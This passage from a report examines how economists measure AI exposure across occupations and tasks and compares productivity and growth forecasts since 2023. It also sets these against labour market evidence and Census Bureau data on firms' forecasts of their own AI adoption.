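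In a harder test, Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of tasks, one with recorded work use and one without. The 2023 ratings put the used task higher about 77 percent of the time, counting ties as half. When both tasks were rated feasible, the figure fell to 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Even so, a large share of use went to E1 tasks, probably because a few very popular ones, such as writing code, account for much of the traffic. The ratings show roughly where use can happen, but are a poor guide to which of the feasible tasks people will hand over first.

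### What the raters' choices do to the score

Language models now produce many of these ratings, and their answers can be unstable. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, asked models to label 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks without giving them any evidence. Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed more than 20 percent of the labels. When the models received news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, fewer than 1.6 percent changed. Occupation scores also moved somewhat closer to recorded Claude use.

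Stable ratings aren't necessarily accurate, and the same team's November paper has more cautious conclusions about evidence. In its tests with seven models, the added material mostly lowered the scores and did not help the models rank individual used tasks above unused ones.

For the November paper's main finding, Mouchel and colleagues replaced the half credit for E2 tasks with values from zero to full credit and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

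| Credit for an E2 task | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the 2023 ratings, changing how tasks exposed only through extra software are counted increases the number of exposed workers thirteenfold, even though the task ratings stay the same. This choice matters less with the 2026 ratings because the newer models rate more tasks as directly exposed and far fewer as exposed only through extra software. The newer models also rate exposure to a more capable system, one that can browse the web and work in office programs, so the raters' opinions are not the only difference between the two columns.

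An E2 label is an input, since anyone can check later whether someone built the software and whether it halved the time a task takes. The weight of one half given to E2 tasks is part of the model because it can't be checked this way, and Mouchel and colleagues call it a choice that no data can settle.

Individual occupations' scores changed a lot when they were also adjusted to Claude use. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. A retraining scheme that used the 2023 list would have ranked court reporters near the top and paralegals in the middle.

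### Jobs in exposed occupations since 2022

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers whose occupations have the most recorded AI use with unemployment among the 30 percent whose occupations have none. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their method would detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, so it can rule out a white-collar recession but not a small effect.

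Young workers are the exception. Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 6 to 16 percent, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Anthropic's economists found in a government survey that people of that age started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result they describe as only just statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers.

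Timing is the most serious challenge to an AI explanation. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk of claiming benefits than other workers. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. The risk in exposed jobs then levelled off, whereas it should have kept rising if chatbots were the cause.

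Frank and colleagues think that interest rates explain much of this. The US central bank began raising them eight months before ChatGPT's release. Once the team let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, the period after the release explained almost nothing more. Without that step, they would have found a large effect and could easily have attributed it to AI.

They also examined graduates' careers on LinkedIn. Those who graduated from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had, and the gap opened before late 2022. A comparison of young workers that starts in November 2022 would therefore make an older decline look like an effect of ChatGPT.

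One reply is that benefit records miss people who have never had a job, which is why Frank and colleagues turned to LinkedIn. High interest rates and the spread of chatbots also overlapped for most of the period, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Employers might have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, but in an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate without changing their hiring plans. A decline that began before ChatGPT doesn't rule out a later contribution from AI, and the data stop before the coding agents of 2026.

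Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports effects of less than 1 percent in Denmark, but falls of 20 to 50 percent in demand for writing, translation and similar skills on online freelance sites. A chart in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, 2026) shows that software developers, who are high on nearly every list of exposed jobs, were close to their highest-ever share of the US labour force in August 2026.

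### Tasks that depend on one another

One explanation for the difference between freelancers and employees is that freelancers sell single tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that because employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, the effect of AI depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. In a *weak bundle*, where this is easy, AI takes over some tasks, the job narrows, and employment falls if customers don't buy much more when the product gets cheaper. In a *strong bundle*, the tasks have to stay with one person, so AI makes that person better at the job without replacing anyone, as has happened with radiologists.

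A numerical example shows why customers matter. Suppose an agency sells marketing campaigns at cost. Each campaign takes a manager 40 hours at $50 an hour, 10 hours for each of the four tasks above, so it costs $2,000. The agency sells 100 campaigns a week and employs 100 managers. AI then takes over the research and strategy completely for $100 a campaign, which cuts the manager's time to 20 hours and the price to $1,100.

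| Extra orders for each 1% cut in price | Campaigns per week | Managers employed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 135 | 67 |
| 1% | 182 | 91 |
| 1.5% | 245 | 123 |

Employment rises once orders grow by more than about 1.16 percent for each 1 percent cut in price. A forecaster who assumed one job lost for each job's worth of automated tasks would predict 50 managers in every row. The capability, the adoption rate and the share of tasks are the same throughout, so any forecast error comes entirely from the model. Tomlinson and colleagues give the historical example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

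The agency's two remaining tasks take as long as before. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), automation changes the remaining tasks too. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, an example of how one bad part can ruin the whole product. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among them.

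Suppose a manager who spends *h* hours on a task reaches a quality of 1 − 1/*h*. With 10 hours for each of the four tasks, each has a quality of 0.9, and the campaign's quality is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If AI does two of the tasks at 0.9, the manager can spend 20 hours on each of the others and raise them to 0.95. The campaign's quality is then 0.9² × 0.95², or 0.73, which is 11 percent higher with the same number of managers. If AI reaches only 0.8 on its two tasks, the campaign's quality drops to 0.58, and the agency is better off not using AI for both.

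In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the gain from automating the others, and firms may have to automate several at once to profit, even when machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up tasks, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

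Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also account for the order in which people do the steps of a job. A person has to check what AI produces, but may need to check only the last step when AI does several in a row. For example, suppose a job has five steps that each take five hours by hand. AI can do three of them, gets each right 90 percent of the time, and leaves a result that takes two hours to check. Failed attempts have to start again.

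If the three steps are next to each other, all three succeed together 73 percent of the time, and checking takes 2/0.73, or 2.7 hours on average. The job then takes 12.7 hours instead of 25. If a manual step separates each from the next, the three steps need separate checks, which take 6.7 hours in total, and the job takes 16.7 hours. Both jobs have 60 percent of their steps exposed, but the first saves about half the time and the second about a third.

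So a firm may also give AI a step that a person does better, because returning it to them would require another check. Improvements in AI can make little difference for a while, then lead firms to reorganise suddenly once AI can do long chains of steps reliably enough.

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea on Claude data and the 2023 ratings. The steps that people gave to AI were consecutive far more often than chance would produce. Similar steps were more likely to go to AI in workflows where the neighbouring steps did too. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those where the exposed steps were scattered used AI less. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the team had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They got similar results with business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order, which makes the finding more credible.

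These models are better at explaining why an exposure score misleads than at replacing it. To use them, a forecaster would have to know in advance how strong each bundle is and how customers will respond to lower prices. Otherwise, the forecaster could label any occupation that survives as a strong bundle and any that shrinks as a weak one. The theory of Demirer and colleagues is the easiest to test because it depends on the order of steps, which people can observe, but they say it doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

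### A wrong rating or a wrong rule?

Defenders can argue that the scores worked as intended. Eloundou and colleagues asked what language models could speed up, and later use largely matched the pattern they described. They also wrote that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation, and Tomlinson and colleagues call it a mistake to infer job or wage losses from their own scores. On this view, reading 57 percent exposure as 57 percent of jobs lost adds a forecast that the scores don't contain.

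That defence is mostly right, and it is stronger than the one available to Frey and Osborne, who sometimes wrote as if the jobs would disappear. But separating desk work from physical work would already predict much of where people use a chatbot, and among the feasible tasks the ratings did little better than chance. Nobody has shown how much the ratings add to that simple split, and Frey and Osborne's scores added little to an even older split. Eloundou and colleagues also conceded that their analysis would largely fail if a list of tasks were a poor description of most jobs, which is close to what the bundle models imply.

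Some ratings were wrong or have gone out of date. Researchers can correct these input errors by replacing the ratings with recorded use, which amounts to a rerun with realised inputs. Massenkoff and McCrory did this and found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed jobs. Frank and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other scores, including one based on Claude use, and the decline still began before ChatGPT. Better inputs have so far not produced support for the rule that exposed jobs disappear. Economists who use exposure shares to estimate growth need a separate rule for getting from tasks to output.

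The rerun is a weak test while use is low, as it was for driverless trucks. If Claude covers a third of the tasks in computer jobs, the effects might be too small to see even if the rule is correct. The rule could start to work as agents take over longer chains of steps, and the data from 2022 to 2025 would show little sign of this in advance.

A score for a whole occupation also can't capture differences between its workers. Freund (2025) projects that in highly exposed office jobs, workers who specialise in processing information will leave and lose pay, while those who are good at coordination and dealing with customers will stay and earn more. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows how a strong bundle of tasks can protect a senior job while eliminating the junior role that used to do the automated task. If AI turns out to have caused the decline in hiring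 of young workers, this would be a plausible mechanism. Even accurate exposure scores would have missed it, because they give a 23-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old programmer the same number.

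## Productivity and growth forecasts since 2023

Since 2023, several economists have used the same rule to estimate output from the tasks exposed to AI, but with different inputs, while others have used similar inputs with a different rule. Comparing their forecasts is the nearest thing to an experiment that separates the effects of inputs from those of models. The comparison shows what the forecasters disagree about, but not who is right, because none of the forecasts has reached its target date.

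### One formula, two answers

The shared rule is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task takes up 2 percent of an economy's spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the sum of such savings over all tasks. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, applied this to AI in a paper that he first circulated that year (Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, is the published version). His calculation needs four numbers:

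TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of total cost

Acemoglu took the share of tasks exposed to AI from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which put it at 19.9 percent when tasks are weighted by their part in GDP. A study of computer vision had found that US firms would save money on only 23 percent of the tasks the technology could do, and he applied that figure to the exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks. In two experiments, AI had made office professionals 40 percent and customer service agents 14 percent more productive, and he used the average, 27 percent. Labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost, so the total cost of an automated task falls by about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage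 points a year.

The first draft of Acemoglu's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71 percent over ten years. The published figure is 0.66 percent, which the paper's formula gives if labour's share is about 0.535. Acemoglu thought this was still too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge. Allowing for harder tasks brought the draft's estimate below 0.55 percent.

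Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own estimates of its inputs. They took the exposed share as 60 percent, from a study that rated the abilities a job needs instead of its tasks. They raised the share worth automating to 50 percent, because the computer vision study's 23 percent assumes that AI never gets cheaper, while the cost of computing had been falling by 22 percent a year. They brought the average saving to 40 percent by adding an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent and by counting the customer service agents' later gains. Their result was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's.

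The table shows how much each input contributes to the gap. The last column gives the results of varying one input at a time in Aghion and Bunel's estimate, across the range they consider plausible.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Annual TFP gain across the input's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 | 0.21 to 0.78 points |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 0.31 to 1.09 points |
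| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.46 to 0.68 points |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 | 0.68 points |
| Annual TFP gain | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 | 0.07 to 1.24 points (all inputs together) |

Exposure explains the largest part of the gap between the two estimates. Much of the threefold difference in exposure probably reflects how raters define the term, since the share can rise from 20 to 60 percent without any change in views of what AI can do. Aghion and Bunel could also have chosen task-based estimates of 18.5 or 19.9 percent. With Acemoglu's exposure figure and their own other inputs, they would have got 0.23 percentage points a year.

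The share worth automating has the largest effect within their range, and its errors will become the most visible over time because it depends on prices. Other pairs of forecasts differ on other inputs. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one that Anthropic made from its own data using the same formula, and attributes the entire gap to the time saved per task. So three of the four inputs are seriously disputed.

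### Changing the model

The best-known larger forecast came earlier, in 2023, when Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity. They judged that AI could automate about a quarter of US work, which is close to Acemoglu's exposure figure. But their estimate covers the ten years after AI has come into wide use, so it doesn't consider whether automation is profitable. This is like assuming that 100 percent of the exposed work is worth automating instead of 23 percent, which multiplies the result by 4.3. The forecast is also conditional on wide use and has no start date.

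OECD economists started with Acemoglu's formula and added a model of how industries interact. If AI makes software and banking cheaper but does little for care homes and construction, people spend a larger share of their money on care and construction, where productivity grows slowly. This slows overall productivity growth, a drag economists call the *Baumol effect*. The OECD's 2024 estimate was 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). A later abstract, reproduced by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か*, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9 points. The Baumol effect lowers the OECD's estimates, so they must exceed Acemoglu's mostly because of higher inputs.

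Two other methods forecast growth without counting tasks. Aghion and Bunel's alternative estimate assumes that AI will raise labour productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s (1.3 points a year) or computers did in the US around 2000 (0.8 points). Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, extrapolates from investment in software and other intangible assets. The abstract of his talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, puts AI's contribution to labour productivity growth at up to 1 point a year in the US and about 0.3 in Europe.

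Some of these forecasts measure labour productivity, and others measure total factor productivity (TFP) or GDP. If firms add machinery and buildings in step with output, labour productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by the labour share. Multiplying the labour productivity figures by a labour share of 0.57 therefore makes them roughly comparable with the TFP figures. The table also includes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a US forecasting group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035.

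| Forecast | Method | As published | TFP points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Four-term formula | TFP up 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | Budget model | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | about 0.09 |
| OECD, 2024 | Formula plus industries | TFP growth up 0.25 to 0.6 points | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Haskel, US | Investment in intangibles | Labour productivity growth up by as much as 1 point | up to 0.57 |
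| Aghion and Bunel | Past revolutions | Labour productivity growth up 0.8 to 1.3 points | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Four-term formula | TFP growth up 0.68 points | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs | Work AI could automate, after wide adoption | Labour productivity growth up 1.5 points | 0.86 |

Estimates from the same formula differ by a factor of ten depending on the inputs. Four quite different methods, from Haskel's investment data to Goldman Sachs's count of automatable work, give estimates that overlap or are within a factor of two of each other. On this evidence, the choice of inputs has mattered more than the choice of model.

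This comparison can't fully separate the effect of models from that of inputs, though, because forecasters choose the two together. Someone who expects a revolution will find the higher exposure rating more convincing. Comparing the models also can't reveal omissions they share. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, starts from the four channels through which Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity. His formula covers automation and help with existing tasks, but leaves out new tasks and further gains in work that machines already do. Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's contribution to research, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. They also leave out weak competition among AI suppliers, which could make the estimate too high.

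### When slow tasks hold back the rest

Hulten's formula weights each saving by the task's share of spending before the change. This works for small savings, but when a task becomes much cheaper, its share of spending can change, making the original weight wrong.

In a *weak-link* model, slow tasks hold back the whole economy. For example, if software read every hospital scan for free, the hospital would still need nurses, because more scans can't replace them. Nurses would take up a growing share of its budget, and their number would limit how many patients it could treat.

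The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily buyers swap one task for another. At σ = 1 every task keeps its share of spending, which is what the formula assumes. Below 1, tasks are weak links, and above 1 buyers switch readily to whatever has become cheap. Suppose AI can do tasks that take up 20 percent of spending, and their cost falls to a fraction *c* of its old level. Output then rises by a factor of

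(0.8 + 0.2 × *c*^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

| Fall in the cost of AI's tasks | Weak links (σ = 0.5) | Constant shares (σ = 1) | Easy switching (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| 90% | 34% | 58% | 180% |
| 99% | 49% | 151% | 1,980% |

The choice of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, hardly matters if AI makes its tasks 10 percent cheaper, but if it makes them 99 percent cheaper, σ determines whether output grows by half or twentyfold. If tasks are weak links, meaning they substitute poorly for one another, output would rise by only 56 percent even if AI did its tasks for free, because the other 80 percent of spending would remain.

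The forecasts above are near the top of this table. Acemoglu's inputs imply that 4.6 percent of tasks become about 15 percent cheaper, and Aghion and Bunel's imply that 30 percent become about 23 percent cheaper. Weak links with σ = 0.5 would reduce either estimate by only about 4 percent of its size. The formula is therefore accurate enough for most of the forecasts economists have debated so far, but it would fail in the cases that worry or excite people most.

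*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a weak-link model with σ = 0.5, built for the Anthropic Institute and run with three sets of inputs. It calls the results scenarios and gives them no probabilities.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Other effects by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment up by a tenth of a point |
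| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in desk jobs down about 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | GDP growing 15% a year; nearly one in five desk workers unemployed |

Differences in inputs alone produce a twentyfold range of results. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks at the start of 2030, people use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks, and the saving is about 36 percent (0.45 in logarithms). With a labour share of 0.6, Hulten's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent. The exact gain is 2.9 percent, so the formula's estimate is already about a tenth too high.

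GDP rises by 8.3 percent in this scenario, much more than TFP, because automation also leads firms to invest in more capital. The 8.3 percent is therefore not comparable with Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, which is a gain in TFP. Korinek and colleagues group the Penn Wharton forecast with Goldman Sachs's, but its gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 fits their modest scenario much better.

The model's rules have more influence on who gets the money. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, wages in the substantial scenario would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds more slowly, which leaves wages only 1.9 percent higher. If it responded slowly enough, wages would fall.

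Other models produce far faster growth than any of these scenarios because they let AI automate research, which then improves AI. In some of them, growth accelerates without limit. This can't happen in Korinek and colleagues' model, where research still depends on physical work and on funding set at a fixed share of GDP. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. They think this probably understates the effect, and they omit some of the feedback between research and automation. If machines become very capable, the choice of model could affect forecasts more than any input, and nobody has data from such an economy to show which model is right.

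### What 69 economists expect

For a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first on their overall view of the future and then assuming each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do it today, and respondents could assume that firms would be slow to use it.

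| Scenario for 2030 | Examples | Average probability, economists | Median GDP growth, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of freelance coding jobs that take a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive anywhere | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers and paralegals; robots work in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |
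| Overall view | | | 2.5% |

In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic partners, the average economist gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. The figures were similar for AI experts (62 percent), the public (59 percent) and superforecasters (55 percent). Yet the median economist expected GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, barely above the 2.4 percent of 2021–25. That is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, which mostly lie near 2 percent.

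Even if the economists were certain of rapid AI progress, they would expect only 3.3 percent, or 3.5 percent by the late 2040s. Weighting the three conditional medians by their probabilities gives 2.5 percent, so the answers are consistent. Doubling the probability of rapid progress at the expense of slow progress would add less than 0.2 percentage points. To explain their forecasts, the economists most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

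The economists forecast TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year by 2030, compared with 0.97 percent recently. They also expect generative AI to assist 10.1 percent of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024. Multiplying that increase by a saving of 27 to 40 percent and a labour share of 0.57 gives a TFP gain of 1.0 to 1.5 percent. Spread over six years, the gain is 0.17 to 0.26 percentage points a year, and the economists' forecast implies a rise of 0.23 points. Their answers therefore match Acemoglu's formula, whether or not they had it in mind, and adoption is the input that holds growth down.

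Karger and colleagues also measured what the economists disagree about. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and split the variance of the pooled forecast into four parts. The split for GDP growth in 2030 was as follows.

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
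| Disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

By this measure, economists disagree roughly fifty times as much about AI's effects as about its capabilities. In forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 40 percent of the variance and disagreement about capabilities for 0.2 percent. This contradicts the common view that disputes about AI and growth come from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

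This split overstates the share of disagreement that is about effects, however. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall view. Disagreement between an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress therefore counts as disagreement about effects. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17 and 60 percent, and the growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 percentage points. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 2 percent of the variance should move from effects to capabilities, which still leaves disagreement about effects six times as large as disagreement about capabilities. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents could picture different AI systems under the same scenario label.

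The sample is a weaker point, as only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited are in the final results. The economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited, and the team corrected for this by reweighting. The survey screen showed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past values. AI experts were more optimistic about rapid progress, expecting growth of 5.3 percent by the late 2040s, still far below the 30 percent that some models produce.

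A later group's forecasts provide a small test of whether capability forecasts drive growth forecasts. In February 2026 the institute's monthly panel, LEAP, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. Either its members believe that firms will not adopt more capable AI any faster, or they gave the higher probability without considering what it implied for the economy.

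### What the accounts show so far

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the national accounts, which have no separate line for AI. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels (2026) of the BEA therefore looked for indirect signs of its effect. They used Census Bureau surveys to find the quarter of sectors where the most firms used AI in 2022, such as information and professional services, and compared productivity there with productivity in other sectors before and after 2021. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the AI-intensive sectors was about 2.1 percentage points a year higher than earlier trends implied, a result unlikely to arise by chance.

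The averages behind this figure give reason to doubt that AI caused it.

| Average TFP growth a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 points |
| Other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 points |

About two fifths of the 2.1 points comes from a slump in the other industries, which AI use in information and professional services can hardly have caused. The rest is too large for AI to explain, given how few firms used it. A sector ranked in the top quarter if only 7.1 percent of its firms were using or testing AI. If AI users in a sector at that threshold each produced as much as the average firm, they would have had to become about 30 percent more productive every year. AI users were probably larger than average, and some sectors were well above the threshold, but the implied gains are still implausible.

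The data also stop in 2023, only about a year after ChatGPT came out. When Highfill and Samuels ranked sectors by their AI use in 2018 instead, the effect fell to 0.9 points and was no longer distinguishable from chance. They call their results preliminary and could not separate industries that use AI from those that make it.

Measurement problems may also hide real gains. Many firms get AI free or bundled with other software, and any input or output that statisticians miss distorts measured TFP. Highfill and Samuels recall the economist Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that computers were missing from the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to agree on how much computers had added to growth, and in that time BEA changed its measure of output and began to count software as investment. A low estimate of AI's contribution today could be a similar measurement error.

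Labour market data don't settle the matter either. Korinek and colleagues observe that the muted effects so far fit both their modest scenario and the early years of an extreme one, because almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The ten-year forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel run to about 2034. Goldman Sachs gave no date for its estimate, and the survey's earliest forecasts are for 2030.

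Even in 2030, a single growth figure will be little evidence of which forecast was right. Once capital has adjusted, Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by about 1 percentage point of GDP growth a year. The median economist's 80 percent range for average growth over the five years to 2030, with no assumption about AI, was 1 to 4 percent, so growth of 2.5 percent would fit either forecast.

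Forecasters can check the inputs sooner. Acemoglu assumes AI will take over or speed up 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years, while Aghion and Bunel assume 30 percent. The economists forecast that 10 percent of work hours will be AI-assisted in 2030 and 40 percent in 2050, which implies about 16 percent in 2034 if the rise is steady. An assisted hour isn't the same as an automated task, since someone may ask a chatbot one question and do the rest alone. But 3.35 percent of hours were already assisted in 2024, when Acemoglu's ten-year period had barely begun, so his 4.6 percent seems more likely to be too low than too high.

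## Firms' and AI companies' forecasts of adoption since 2023

The growth forecasts for 2030 and beyond depend on how much of the economy uses AI, and data on that already exist. Every two weeks since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Answers to the second question are forecasts that can be checked six months later.

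### Six months ahead

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million employers, divided into six panels, and contacts each panel once every 12 weeks. About 16 percent reply, and the Bureau weights the replies to represent all employers (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 2024). Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether each business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks.

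Firms' early forecasts of their own AI use were too high. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported that 6.5 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months. The share using AI was 5.4 percent in late February 2024, and growth figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, imply that it was still about 5.7 percent that September.

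Later forecasts were more accurate. The survey's 2026 paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reports that 18 percent of firms were using AI around the end of 2025 and 22 percent expected to be using it within six months. The figures in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker from the consultancy Kent Applied, average 21 percent for the matching period.

| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected within six months | Using AI about six months later | Miss |
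|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 1.1 points too high |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | about 5.7% | 0.9 too high |
| Start of 2025 | about 7% | about 9% | about 9% | Close |
| Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% | 22% | 21% | About 1 too high |
| Late April 2026 | 19.5% | At most 23% | 25% | At least 2 too low |

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the share of firms in each industry that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports that the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected pace.

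Two points is large relative to the share's average rise of about 2.5 points in the five forecasts above. Accuracy also varied greatly between industries. According to the trade site TechInformed, firms in finance and in professional services still underestimated their growth in their late-2025 forecasts. Part of the variation is probably measurement error, because each comparison uses two sector figures, and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts the standard error of each at 1 to 3 points.

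Highfill and Samuels think the sequence may show firms learning to judge their own uses for AI, though they want more years of data. The newest forecasts count against that idea, because firms did not predict that adoption would speed up. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, depending on the survey round. Actual use passed 23 percent in August and reached 25 percent by the start of November.

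Firms had foreseen an earlier acceleration in AI use. Goldschlag compared each forecast with its outcome and found that expectations began to climb in August 2024, while use was still growing at its old rate. Use began to grow faster about six months later.

### Reasons for adopting and what followed

Firms were much worse at forecasting what AI would do to their headcount. In early 2024, about 5 percent of firms using AI said it had changed their number of employees, and they expected that share to rise to nearly 12 percent within six months. When the Bureau repeated the question two years later, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their headcount, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In the first round, about 27 percent of AI-using firms had given AI tasks that workers used to do, roughly ten times the share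 that had cut staff.

The mix of AI users changed a lot between the two survey rounds, so this comparison is imperfect. But the adoption and jobs forecasts came from the same survey and the same kind of respondent, and the adoption forecast was far more accurate. This suggests that the error in the jobs forecast came more from the rule linking AI use to jobs than from the adoption input.

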